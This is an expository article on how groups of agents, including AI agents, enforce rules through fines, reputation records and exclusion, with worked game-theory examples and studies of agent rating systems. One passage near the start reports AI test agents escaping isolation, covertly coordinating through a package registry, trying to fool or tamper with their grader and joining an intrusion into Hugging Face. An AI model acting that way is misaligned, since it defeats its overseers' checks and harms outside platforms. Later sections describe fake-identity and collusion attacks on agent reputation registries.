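# Third-party punishment, reputation and ostracism of deviant agents

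## Deviant agents and the third parties who can act against them

Third-party punishment, reputation and ostracism are ways for members of a group to enforce rules on one another. The members may be people, firms or computer programs acting on someone's behalf, as long as each makes its own choices and those choices affect the others. Economists and biologists have studied such enforcement for decades, largely to explain why strangers cooperate. People who build and oversee populations of AI agents now have to design for the same problem. When one agent finds a way to profit at the others' expense, the designer needs to know what the others can do about it and whether they will.

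### Harmful conduct and odd conduct

A *deviant agent* is a member whose conduct departs from the rule the others follow, whether or not it harms anyone. An agent that takes from a common fund is deviant, and so is one that pays its full share but spends its earnings on something nobody else wants, though only the first leaves anyone worse off. A mechanism that punishes any departure will punish both, and a group can sustain sanctions against harmless deviants as steadily as against thieves. A designer who wants to stop harm therefore has to specify the harm in the rule.

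Enforcers observe agents' conduct and can only guess at the goals behind it. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On that view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. A violation is then weak evidence of an unusual goal, since an ordinary agent in the same position might have done likewise. A more worrying problem is that an agent with a hostile goal may behave perfectly for as long as somebody is watching it.

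Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, treated an individual's behaviour as a statistical sample from which the enforcer estimates a lasting propensity to offend. A longer record gives a better estimate. A first offence may be close to an accident, which is one reason he gave for punishing it lightly.

Even a long record of what agents did may not establish how they came to do it, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) point out about one incident in *Alignment by Socialization*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, each in what was meant to be an isolated environment. The agents found a package registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform widely used for open AI development. Independent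 investigators concluded that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. They also documented refusals and restraint by some agents.

The case also complicates the definition of deviance, because more agents joined the intrusion than stayed out. If deviance means departing from what most of the group does, the agents that refused were the deviants. Before anyone enforces a rule, someone has to decide whether to define deviance by the designer's rules or by the group's usual behavior.

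### A game with five agents

The incentives can be worked out exactly in what economists call a public goods game. Five agents hold 20 tokens each, and the rule is that everyone puts all 20 into a common pot. Whoever runs the game doubles the pot and divides it equally among the five, whether or not they contributed.

If all five contribute, the pot holds 100 tokens, doubles to 200 and pays each agent 40. If one agent keeps its tokens, the pot holds 80, doubles to 160 and pays everyone 32. The deviant still has its original 20, so it ends with 52. It gains 12 tokens by deviating, while the other four lose 8 each. The group's total falls from 200 to 180.

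| Agents contributing | Each contributor ends with | Each agent that keeps its tokens ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | – |
| 4 | 32 | 52 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Each token in the pot pays two-fifths of a token to every agent, including the contributor. An agent therefore loses three-fifths of a token for each one it contributes, whatever the others do, and always ends with 12 more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. If all five agents follow this reasoning, each ends with 20, half of what full cooperation would have given them. Payoffs fall gradually as more agents deviate. Two deviants end with 44 each, which is still more than under full cooperation, but with three, even the deviants end with less than under full cooperation.

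### What the others can do

The other agents can respond in three ways. The first is *costly punishment*, in which an agent gives up some of its own tokens to make the deviant lose tokens. The second works through *reputation*, a record or shared opinion of past conduct that others consult when deciding how to treat an agent. The third is *ostracism*, or exclusion, in which agents refuse to deal with the deviant or expel it.

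Punishment harms a deviant agent immediately, but a bad reputation has no effect until others act on it, often by excluding the agent. In the five-agent game, an expelled agent has only its own 20 tokens in each later round. If the remaining four keep contributing, they still make 40 each, because their combined 80 tokens double to 160. The expelled agent therefore gets 20 fewer tokens a round than it would by staying in and contributing.

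A *third party* is an agent that is not a victim of a violation but can respond to it, and *third-party punishment* is a sanction that such an agent imposes. Strictly, the game above has no third party, because the deviant has taken 8 tokens from each of the other four agents. A sixth agent that watched the round from outside would be one. If a sanction brings the deviant back to contributing, each victim recovers 8 tokens in the next round and the sixth agent recovers nothing, so their motives for punishing differ.

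Designers still need third parties, because victims may be too weak to respond, may never learn what happened, or may have lost too little to care. If 50 agents play the same game instead of five, a deviant gains 19.2 tokens and each of the others loses 0.8. Most victims then have hardly more reason to act than a bystander does.

An agent that cares only about its own tokens will not give them up to punish a violator on a stranger's behalf. But there is some evidence from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, that bystanders will respond in ways that take little effort. *MoltNet* (2026) followed the spread there of a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, which filled some communities with machine-readable posts. Of 60 third-party communities that discussed the scheme but had not been invaded by it, 30 complained. Observation of this kind is new; *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*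 (2026) notes that earlier evidence on how norms emerge among artificial agents came from simulations. The complaints are evidence that agents will speak up, but because a complaint is only a few words long and takes nothing from the violator, they don't show whether agents would give up tokens to punish one.

### When a sanction deters

A sanction deters an agent that weighs its prospects if

*probability of detection × loss imposed > gain from deviating.*

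Stigler proposed the left-hand side as a first approximation of expected punishment, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. In the five-agent game, deviating gains an agent 12 tokens. If enforcers catch every deviation, any loss above 12 tokens is enough to deter it. If they catch half, the loss has to exceed 24, and if they catch a quarter, 48. A lone deviant ends the round with 52 tokens and cannot pay a larger fine from them, so once the chance of detection drops below about 23%, no fine it can afford will deter it. Exclusion avoids this limit by taking away future earnings, 20 tokens for each round the agent is excluded.

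Mistakes weaken the condition. Suppose enforcers catch a deviant with probability *p* but also punish an innocent contributor with probability *q*. The contributor now expects to lose something too, so only the difference between the two probabilities deters:

*(p − q) × loss imposed > gain from deviating.*

When *p* is one half and *q* is one tenth, the required loss rises from 24 tokens to 30. Stigler likewise argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the gap between what the guilty and the innocent can expect.

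Designers can spend less on monitoring and keep the expected fine the same by raising the fine, but a large flat fine gives agents no reason to limit their offence. Stigler argued that penalties have to rise with the offence, because if the law takes a thief's hand for stealing five dollars, the thief might as well steal five thousand. Similarly, under a flat fine, an agent that intends to keep 5 tokens whatever happens has no reason not to keep all 20. A charge on each token kept avoids this. Contributing a token costs its owner 0.6, so if the probability of detection is one half, a charge above 1.2 per token is enough. A higher fine may also not fully make up for less monitoring. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. If AI agents respond in the same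 way, a large fine that is rarely imposed will deter less than a smaller, more likely fine with the same expected value.

An arrangement that lasts must do more than deter one agent in one round. An arrangement is *stable* when no agent, and no small group of newcomers, gains by behaving differently. Suppose an outside operator sees every contribution and fines each deviant 15 tokens. A lone deviant then ends with 37 tokens instead of the 40 it would have by contributing. If two newcomers replace two contributors and keep their tokens, each ends with 29. Nobody gains, so contributing is stable. Without the fine, the lone deviant would end with 52, so contributing would not be stable.

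A stable arrangement isn't necessarily a good one, though. Without a fine, it is also stable for all five agents to keep their tokens, since any agent that contributes alone ends up with 8 tokens instead of 20. The operator in the example is also unpaid. If members have to pay for the fining themselves, an agent can do well by contributing to the pot and leaving the fining to others.

### Sanctions as selection among AI agents

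Deterrence requires an agent that foresees the sanction. But a sanction can change the behaviour of a population of AI agents even when none of them foresees it, because people decide which agents continue to exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing their adaptation to the demands of their environment. The strongest at present is training, which adjusts a model's parameters toward whatever its objective rewards. After training, developers and users replace agents that perform badly, regulators can ban a model, and successful agents get copied. An agent that loses reward or access through a sanction is therefore more likely to be retrained or dropped. Hammond and colleagues add that this selection can be much faster than biological evolution, because developers can rewrite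 an agent's software almost at will.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, isolated the effect. They gave populations of 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The experimenters never told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

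Average accuracy rose from 37% in the first round to 94% in the last. Because of the fine, an agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round on average and uses up its starting balance in about five rounds, while one that is right more than 80% of the time makes a profit. Selection against inaccurate agents probably accounts for only part of the rise. In a control condition, where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%. This change was not statistically significant, but it may have occurred because the rewording step tends to produce more careful prompts. The final gap between 94% and 67% was significant.

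A third condition suggests that penalizing one trait may select for another, which should worry anyone who designs sanctions. In this condition, wrong answers carried no penalty, and agents lost one unit for each token of text they produced. Text output fell by about half, as intended, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also worked through less of the calculation, so the penalty on length selected against correctness.

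Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting systems on their performance relative to others can favour aggressive or spiteful dispositions, because one agent's loss then becomes another's gain. The five-agent game shows a milder version of this problem. If deviants are certain to be fined 15 tokens, an agent that deviates ends up with 37 instead of 40, so an agent that maximises its own payoff will contribute. But the four contributors in a deviant's group end up with only 32 each, so a developer who copies the best earner in each group will copy the deviant. The fine must exceed 20 tokens to reverse that ranking, although anything above 12 is enough to deter deviation. A developer who compares agents across many groups would see contributors earning 40 in groups without a deviant, and might choose one of those.

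Intermittent enforcement can leave most of a population breaking a rule, even when the sanction is lethal. Brennan and colleagues model a population of copies of one agent, each of which must either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the conduct in 20%, in each case for all copies at once, and copies that made the other choice leave no successors. If all copies always make the same choice, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards the other one. Long-run growth is highest when 80% of the copies pursue the task and 20% observe the rule. This result depends on rule-following being just as fatal in the generations that reward the task. Where the environment never rewards a violation, the model predicts that violations disappear. Brennan and colleagues illustrate their theory with small neural networks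 but do not claim that it describes deployed language models.

Enforcers are also under selection. An agent that spends tokens to punish ends the round with fewer than one that stands by, so a developer who copies high earners will tend to eliminate punishers. Breeding agents to want to punish is a poor way to compensate. Hammond and colleagues accept that willingness to punish defectors is critical to cooperation in many settings, but they consider vengefulness a crude tool and would prefer punishments calibrated to avoid needless losses.

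## Identifying deviants through records and reputation

An agent that refuses to help a deviant keeps the resources it would have used to help, so it does not end up with less than the others, unlike an agent that pays to fine deviants. But it has to know which agents are deviants. In a large population most encounters are between strangers, so an agent has to judge its partner by how that partner treated others.

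### Helping agents that have helped others

Biologists call cooperation of this kind *indirect reciprocity*. In the standard model, which *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* summarises, agents meet in pairs. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost to give the other, the recipient, a larger benefit. Suppose helping costs the donor 1 token and is worth 5 to the recipient. Cooperation then takes three steps:

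1. A meets B and helps, which costs A 1 token and gives B 5.
2. Observers update A's record. Helping earns A a good record, and refusing would have earned it a bad one.
3. Later, A needs help from C, which has never dealt with it. C looks for A's record and helps unless it finds a bad one.

Whether A gains by helping B depends on how likely C is to find the record. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, derive the condition. Call the probability *q*. If A helps B, then C will help A whether or not it finds the record, and A ends with 5 − 1 = 4 tokens. If A refuses, C helps only when it fails to find the record, so A can expect 5 × (1 − *q*). Helping is the better choice when 4 exceeds 5 × (1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above 0.2. In general, agents have reason to help when

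*probability of knowing the record > cost ÷ benefit.*

If C has an even chance of finding the record, A expects 2.5 tokens from refusing and 4 from helping. If the chance is one in ten, A expects 4.5 from refusing and will refuse. This is the same deterrence condition as in the five-agent game, with the 5 tokens of lost help as the fine and 1 token as the gain from deviating. The calculation assumes that observers report truthfully and that A will need help about as often as others need it from A. The second assumption fails for an agent that is about to leave the population, so a bad record does not deter it.

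Missing some actions need not weaken the incentive to help, as long as old records stay in force. Kim and Murase consider observers who leave an agent's record unchanged when they miss an action. If they see one action in four, a refusal spoils A's record only a quarter of the time, but a spoiled record lasts four times as long on average. The two effects cancel exactly, so the condition for helping stays the same. The incentive does weaken when C cannot find the record and treats A as unknown. If that happens three times in four, *q* is 0.25, barely above the threshold. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) had already studied records that players or observers may be unable to find. A designer who can observe only some actions therefore does better to keep old records than to let them lapse, provided agents stay long enough for observers to correct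 their records.

### Judging an agent that refuses a deviant

Suppose A now meets D, which has a bad record, and refuses to help it. Observers need an *assessment rule* to decide how this refusal changes A's own record.

The simplest rule is *image scoring*, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in 1998. An agent gets a good record for helping anyone and a bad one for refusing anyone. A therefore gets a bad record for refusing D, even though A was treating a deviant as the system requires. If C has an even chance of finding A's record, A saves 1 token by refusing D but loses 2.5 in expected help, so it does better to help D.

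Adjusting *q* cannot solve this. Agent A helps agents with good records only if *q* × 5 is greater than 1. Under image scoring, it refuses agents with bad records only if *q* × 5 is less than 1. Records reliable enough to make agents help one another therefore also make agents help deviants. If an agent refuses to help a deviant anyway, it gets a bad record, and so does the next agent if it refuses to help the first.

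To avoid this, observers also have to consider the recipient's record. Under *simple standing*, an agent gets a bad record for refusing to help a good agent but not for refusing to help a bad one. *Stern judging* also gives a bad record to any agent that helps a bad one. In the model of *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024), these two rules are the only stable ones that achieve full cooperation when errors are rare.

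| Assessment rule | What observers consider | A refuses deviant D | A helps deviant D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | A's action | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | A's action and D's record | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | A's action and D's record | Good | Bad |
| Leading eight | A's action and both records | Good, if A's record was good | Depends on the rule |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched all the rules that use the donor's record, the recipient's record and the donor's action. Each of the three has two possible values, so there are eight situations and 256 ways to assign good or bad records to them. Eight of these rules, known as the *leading eight*, keep cooperation stable and productive. All eight give a good record to agents that help a good agent and to good agents that refuse to help a bad one, and a bad record to agents that refuse to help a good agent. They differ only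 in the three remaining situations, all of which involve a bad recipient. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived every stable rule for public records with errors, and their method reproduces these eight.

A log therefore has to show who refused whom and what record the recipient had at the time. Without that record, later readers can't tell an enforcer from a deviant.

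### Errors and private opinions

With a shared record, cooperation can survive a fair number of mistakes. For two of the leading eight, Kim and Murase give the required ratio of benefit to cost as

*1 ÷ [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μᵢ)(1 − ε)],*

where μ is the chance that observers assign the wrong record, μᵢ the chance that an agent tries to help but fails, and ε the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help. If all three are 10%, the benefit has to be at least 1.54 times the cost. In the example it is 5 times the cost.

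This tolerance is much weaker when agents keep their own opinions. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa in effect assumed a central authority whose judgments everyone adopts. Without one, A might misread one of B's actions and decide that B is bad, while E still thinks B is good. If A then refuses to help B, E thinks worse of A for refusing to help a good agent, but an observer that made the same mistake as A approves. Observers now disagree about A as well as B, which will affect how they judge anyone who deals with A.

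*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of the leading eight stop being stable once agents sometimes misperceive one another's actions. Even when one of these strategies takes hold, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably. Kim and Murase cite a stronger result from later work, that no assessment rule can keep cooperation stable in a population that shares one strategy if agents' opinions are completely independent. So besides having a good assessment rule, agents have to apply it to roughly the same facts.

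One way to do this is to use a graded score instead of a verdict of good or bad. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that this can restore stability. Agents can also share their opinions. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained learning agents that averaged their opinions with those of their neighbours, and found that the reach of this gossip affected how much they cooperated. The most direct solution is a single public record, but maintaining one takes resources, and agents can use it without contributing. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, propose giving such agents a bad record in advance, which in their model stabilises cooperation under a broad range of conditions.

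### Reputation in groups

An agent that contributes to a common pot cannot refuse one member without refusing them all. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a public goods game with three players drawn at random from a large population. They tested which combinations of assessment rule and strategy were stable. With a pot that doubles, as in the five-agent game, 656 combinations sustained some cooperation. When they cut the multiplier to 1.1, only 128 remained. All 128 follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", which means that an agent contributes if every other player has a good record and keeps its tokens if exactly one has a bad record. The same principle did best in groups of four.

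The rule is severe in the five-agent game. If the other four halt instead of contributing alongside a known deviant, everyone ends with 20 tokens. The deviant loses 32 tokens and each enforcer loses 12, so the group's total falls from 180 to 100. It is easy to get agents to carry out this sanction because each one earns the most by keeping its tokens anyway. The group loses so much because the rule punishes everyone for one member's conduct, which expelling the deviant would avoid.

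Groups can also get stuck in general defection, whereas in models of pairs, a population in which nearly everyone has a bad record recovers by itself, because an occasional error in someone's favour gives others a good agent to help. Wei and colleagues found that 12 of the 128 combinations have a tipping point. If the share of agents with good records drops below it, a bad agent hardly ever meets enough good ones to regain a good record, and defection spreads through the population. They suggest giving bad agents a realistic way to regain a good record and keeping undeserved bad records from becoming much more common than undeserved good ones.

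Wei and colleagues also tested whether language models would judge by suitable rules. They described the three-player game to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked them to approve or disapprove of each action, 50 times for each situation. To avoid hinting at an answer, they called the actions X and Y instead of cooperating and defecting. Given only the basic facts, both models approved of helping and disapproved of refusing in nearly every situation, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt explained what the leading eight have in common, or said that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riding, the models approved of refusals more often. The change was largest when both other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player's refusal in a minority of cases.

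These are older models in a stylised game, and newer models may do better. Still, a system that asks a language model for an overall verdict risks lowering the ratings of the agents that enforce its rules. It would be safer to use the model only to establish what happened and a fixed table to assign the new record.

### When to punish as well as refuse

Losing help may not be enough of a threat when records are hard to find. Suppose *q* is 0.15. A bad record then costs an agent 0.75 tokens in expected help, less than the 1 token it saves by refusing. Now let C punish agents with bad records, paying 1 token to take 3 from them. The difference between a good and a bad record grows from 5 tokens to 8, and the expected loss rises to 1.2. According to Kim and Murase, such a norm is stable when

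*q × (benefit + damage from punishment)*

exceeds both the cost of helping and the cost of punishing. In this example, the threshold for *q* falls from 0.2 to 0.125. To give C a reason to pay for the punishment, observers must give a bad record to an agent that meets a deviant and merely refuses to help.

An earlier paper, *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009), concluded that in most cases a population does better by withholding help from defectors than by punishing them. Kim and Murase attribute the difference in results to the kind of error. Punishment helps when records go missing or when observers mistake a refusal for help, because these errors let deviants escape but do not harm cooperative agents. It does harm when observers often assign the wrong record, or when agents often try to help and fail. Many innocent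 agents then get bad records, and because each punishment destroys 4 tokens, payoffs can fall below those in a population where nobody helps. If observers miss some actions but keep the old records, punishment is unnecessary.

A designer should therefore learn which errors a monitoring system makes before adding fines to it. Kim and Murase also find that full cooperation requires agents to help those whose records they cannot find, which they compare to the legal presumption of innocence.

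### Enforcement without records

Agents can enforce cooperation without recognising one another, though the method is crude. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) analyses a population whose members meet in random pairs and know only what happened in their own encounters. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone it meets. Those partners start defecting too, so one deviation eventually ends cooperation for everyone, including the deviant. If agents are patient enough and the payoffs are suitable, the prospect of this collapse deters them from defecting first.

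The threat is weaker in a large population. The number of defecting agents can at most double each round, so defection takes at least ten rounds to spread through 1,000 agents, and the deviant keeps finding partners to exploit during that time. Mistakes are a greater problem, because a single accidental defection spreads like a deliberate one, and the victims are mostly agents that did nothing wrong.

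Kandori contrasted this with a population in which every agent carries a label that its current partner can see. After each encounter, the label changes according to the two agents' previous labels and what they did. Others punish a deviant for a fixed number of rounds and then restore it to good standing. This works in a population of any size, and the punishment falls on the deviant. Partners need to see only the label, not the agent's full history. However, the system requires that agents cannot exchange a bad label for a new one.

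### New names and copies

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people with bad reputations can return under another name, as they can on the internet. Established members cannot tell a returning deviant from an honest newcomer, so they have to treat all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick found that a good deal of cooperation can survive under these conditions, but some loss is unavoidable. This conflicts with the advice to help unknown agents, which is sound only as long as deviants cannot return under a new identity.

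In the five-agent game, enforcers who catch a quarter of deviations have to impose a loss above 48 tokens to outweigh the gain of 12. Suppose a new identity costs 10 tokens. A deviant that gets caught can then abandon its old identity and return with a clean record, so no sanction can cost it more than the price of a new identity. Its expected loss per deviation is 2.5 tokens, which leaves a net gain of 9.5. Better monitoring would not solve the problem, because even a deviant that is caught every time pays 10 tokens to gain 12.

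The designer could charge more than 48 tokens for an identity, but every honest newcomer would have to pay that too. Another option is probation. A newcomer that has to wait outside the group for two rounds earns 20 tokens instead of 40 in each, so the wait and the 10-token fee together cost it 50. This would deter deviants that start the wait only after getting caught. But an agent can register spare identities in advance and let them all serve probation at once, and then a replacement again costs it 10 tokens.

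A refundable deposit is harder to get around. If each identity requires a deposit of 39 tokens, which the agent forfeits when caught and recovers when it leaves, the total loss from being caught is 49 tokens. An agent with ten identities has to put up ten deposits. Honest agents get their deposits back, unless enforcers convict them by mistake.

Friedman and Resnick also considered giving each person one identifier that they cannot replace. This is harder with software agents, because one operator can run any number of them. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions will probably behave alike, so the record of one is evidence about the other, but someone who sees only their names cannot tell that they are copies. An operator can also replace the model behind an established name, which gives the new agent a record it did not earn. Attaching records to operators would deal with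 both problems, but a large operator's honest agents could then suffer for one deviant.

### How Cairn scores agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) describes Cairn, a public rating service for AI agents. An agent can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and submit a rating between 0 and 1 afterwards. Only an agent's users rate it, so an agent does not lower its own score by refusing to deal with a deviant.

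Cairn starts everyone off with the equivalent of one perfect and one worst rating, so the average is (1 + sum of ratings) ÷ (2 + number of ratings). It then pulls this average toward 0.5 when there is little evidence:

*score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5,*

where confidence is the number of ratings divided by that number plus 3. A single worst rating lowers a new agent's score from 0.5 only to 0.46. Ten of them lower it to 0.18. Raters can give less weight to weak evidence, such as inspecting a tool without running it.

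Ratings lose half their weight every three days, because the services that Cairn tracks change and old experience becomes misleading. Deviants can therefore also escape a bad record by waiting. After twelve days without new ratings, the agent with ten of the lowest possible ratings is back at 0.48, almost the same score as an agent that nobody has rated. New agents can also qualify for recommendation quickly. Cairn's recommendations leave out anything with a confidence below 0.3, but two perfect ratings give a new agent a confidence of 0.4 and a score of 0.6. Raters need a key to submit ratings, which may slow down an agent that wants to invent some, but Chard and colleagues acknowledge that fake identities remain a fundamental threat.

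In simulations averaged over 100 runs, scores came within 0.017 of agents' true accuracy on average when agents gave wrong answers at a fixed rate and everyone rated truthfully. For identifying agents that always answered wrongly, the system's F1 score (1 means it flags all of them and nobody else) was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with higher scores. F1 fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone whose score was too low, because nobody used the suspected agents any more and so nobody produced the ratings needed to confirm the suspicion. Ostracism based on records can therefore prevent new records from being made, so a designer may have to keep sending some low-risk work to suspects.

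Dishonest raters had little effect while they were in the minority. Slanderers, which gave every other agent the worst rating, caused almost no false accusations until their numbers approached those of the honest raters. The system then flagged nearly every honest agent. Colluding agents rated one another as perfect and outsiders as worthless. When partners were chosen at random, the system detected colluders as long as they were a minority, but detection collapsed beyond that. Other deviants behaved well at first and then began answering wrongly. The system caught 95% of these within the simulated period and the rest when the simulation ran longer. As the evidence against such an agent decayed, others began using it again, and the system had to catch it again.

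A field test on Moltbook suggests that popularity is a poor substitute for such ratings. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03) or with karma (0.02), the site's measure of standing. A second language model gave largely similar ratings, although the two might share biases.

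Agents that search Cairn for a suitable tool may also miss its warnings, so a tool's absence from the search results is not evidence that it is safe. When the researchers searched by task description, the tool an agent had used appeared in the first five results 34% of the time if most of the tool's ratings were negative, and 72% of the time otherwise.

### What happened in open registries

Cairn's scoring depends on most raters being honest, but someone with enough easily created identities can outnumber the honest raters. This seems to have happened under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can write to. It specifies three public registries, for agents' identities, clients' ratings and independent checks of agents' work. In an early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025),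 each agent, on accepting a task, authorised the client to rate it. The version that went live in January 2026 lets any account rate any agent, except that owners and operators cannot rate their own.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Identities are easy to stockpile, and one Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents. Owners can also transfer identities and edit their registration files, so an agent's record may describe a program that no longer uses that identity.

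Ratings were nearly as easy to produce, because an owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by funding a new account. The median cost of a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum, and on each blockchain a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score above 90. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. Ruining a reputation was just as cheap, because the registry's default summary is a plain average with practically no limit on the values it accepts. One extreme rating could have taken the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, down to zero. On every blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence that the rater had paid the agent or given it a task.

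To look for fake raters, Xiong and colleagues traced where each account first got its money and grouped accounts that shared a source. This suggested that 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base were coordinated. Some may be genuine, since unrelated people can get money from the same source, but the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and wording. On Base, the suspect raters supplied 92.6% of all ratings, far above the share at which detection collapsed in Cairn's simulations. Without those ratings, only 13.2% of rated agents on Base would have any usable record. Even if every remaining rating is accurate, that is below the threshold of 0.2 for a benefit five times the cost.

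The standard leaves scoring and protection against fake accounts to other services, and Xiong and colleagues found that adequate ones do not yet exist. They recommend replacing the average with a median, which an attacker can control only by corrupting about half the ratings, and limiting how much any one rater can contribute. A median gives no protection where fake accounts already supply most of the ratings, so they also recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task and counting accounts with a common funder as one. However, grouping agents by owner or funder could combine agents that have different operators. One platform on Base, for example, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

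Other proposals would make bad records harder to escape. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities on different blockchains to one main account and keeping penalties there even after the agent removes a link. The agent then could not clear its record on one blockchain by registering there again, unless it also changed its main account. *AgentValve* (2026) limits the harm that new identities can do by limiting payments to a group of accounts. The limit depends on the capacity that honest agents outside the group have extended to the group, so creating more accounts inside it does not raise the limit.

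## What costly punishment achieves and what it costs

Unlike a refusal to contribute, a fine targets only the deviant, but the punisher has to pay to impose it. A designer who lets agents fine one another therefore has to decide how many tokens the punisher spends and how many the target loses. In the best-known experiments, each token the punisher spends takes three from the target.

### The price of a fine

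Suppose one of the five agents keeps its 20 tokens and ends the round with 52, while each contributor has 32. One contributor then spends 5 tokens to remove 15 from the deviant. The deviant drops to 37, less than the 40 it would have earned by contributing, and the punisher drops to 27. The punishment destroys 20 tokens in total, so the group's total falls from 180 to 160. If the deviant contributes in the next round, the group earns 200 instead of 180, which makes up the loss.

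The punisher also gains 3 tokens overall in that case, because it spent 5 and recovers 8. If the designer reshuffled the groups after every round, the punisher would recover nothing, like a third party.

A fine has to remove at least 12 tokens to cancel the gain from deviating. The appeal of punishment depends on how many tokens a fine removes for each token the punisher spends, and the cost of a large enough fine falls quickly as that ratio rises.

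| Tokens removed per token spent | Cost of removing 12 tokens | Tokens destroyed in total | Punisher's net gain if the deviant contributes in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | –4 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | 5 |

Punishment costs more when enforcers miss some deviations, because the fine must be larger to deter them. When enforcers catch half of all deviations, the fine must exceed 24 tokens. At three to one, imposing it costs more than 8 tokens, and a victim recovers only 8 in the next round. When enforcers catch a quarter, a victim that pays for the fine alone gives up more than half of its 32 tokens.

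A lone punisher also has trouble catching up with the deviant. It has to spend 10 tokens to bring them both to 22, while the contributors that didn't punish still have 32.

People respond to the ratio much as the table suggests. Nikiforakis and Normann (2008), in *A comparative statics analysis of punishment in public-good experiments*, varied it and found that contributions rose as fines became more effective. When fines were too weak, punishment failed to stop cooperation from declining and left groups poorer than they would have been without it. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, varied the fee and the fine separately. Punishment sustained cooperation only when the fee was low and the fine was high, and even then the fees and fines together exceeded the gains from the extra cooperation.

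Making fines cheap to impose also makes it cheap for agents to take revenge or punish cooperators. A ratio of three to one, where the target loses three units for each unit the punisher pays, seems a reasonable place to start. The designer can adjust it after seeing which agents impose fines and which are fined.

### Experiments with strangers

In laboratory experiments, people pay to fine others even when they cannot get the money back. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) had 240 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student started a round with 20 units, and every unit put in the pot paid 0.4 units to each member, the same return as in the five-agent game. After seeing what the others had contributed, members could spend one unit to take three from another member. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice.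 As Sigmund (2007) points out, punishers in this design know that only other people will benefit if a target reforms.

The students played six rounds with punishment and six without. About three quarters contributed 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while about the same share contributed 15 or more in the last round with it. More than four fifths of the students punished someone at least once.

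The fines also varied with the offence, roughly like a charge on each token kept. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, reported that the further a member's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more heavily the others punished, though nobody had told them to do this.

The experiment shows that people will pay to punish someone they will never meet again, but because those punishers were also victims, it doesn't show what an uninvolved observer would do.

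### Victims and bystanders

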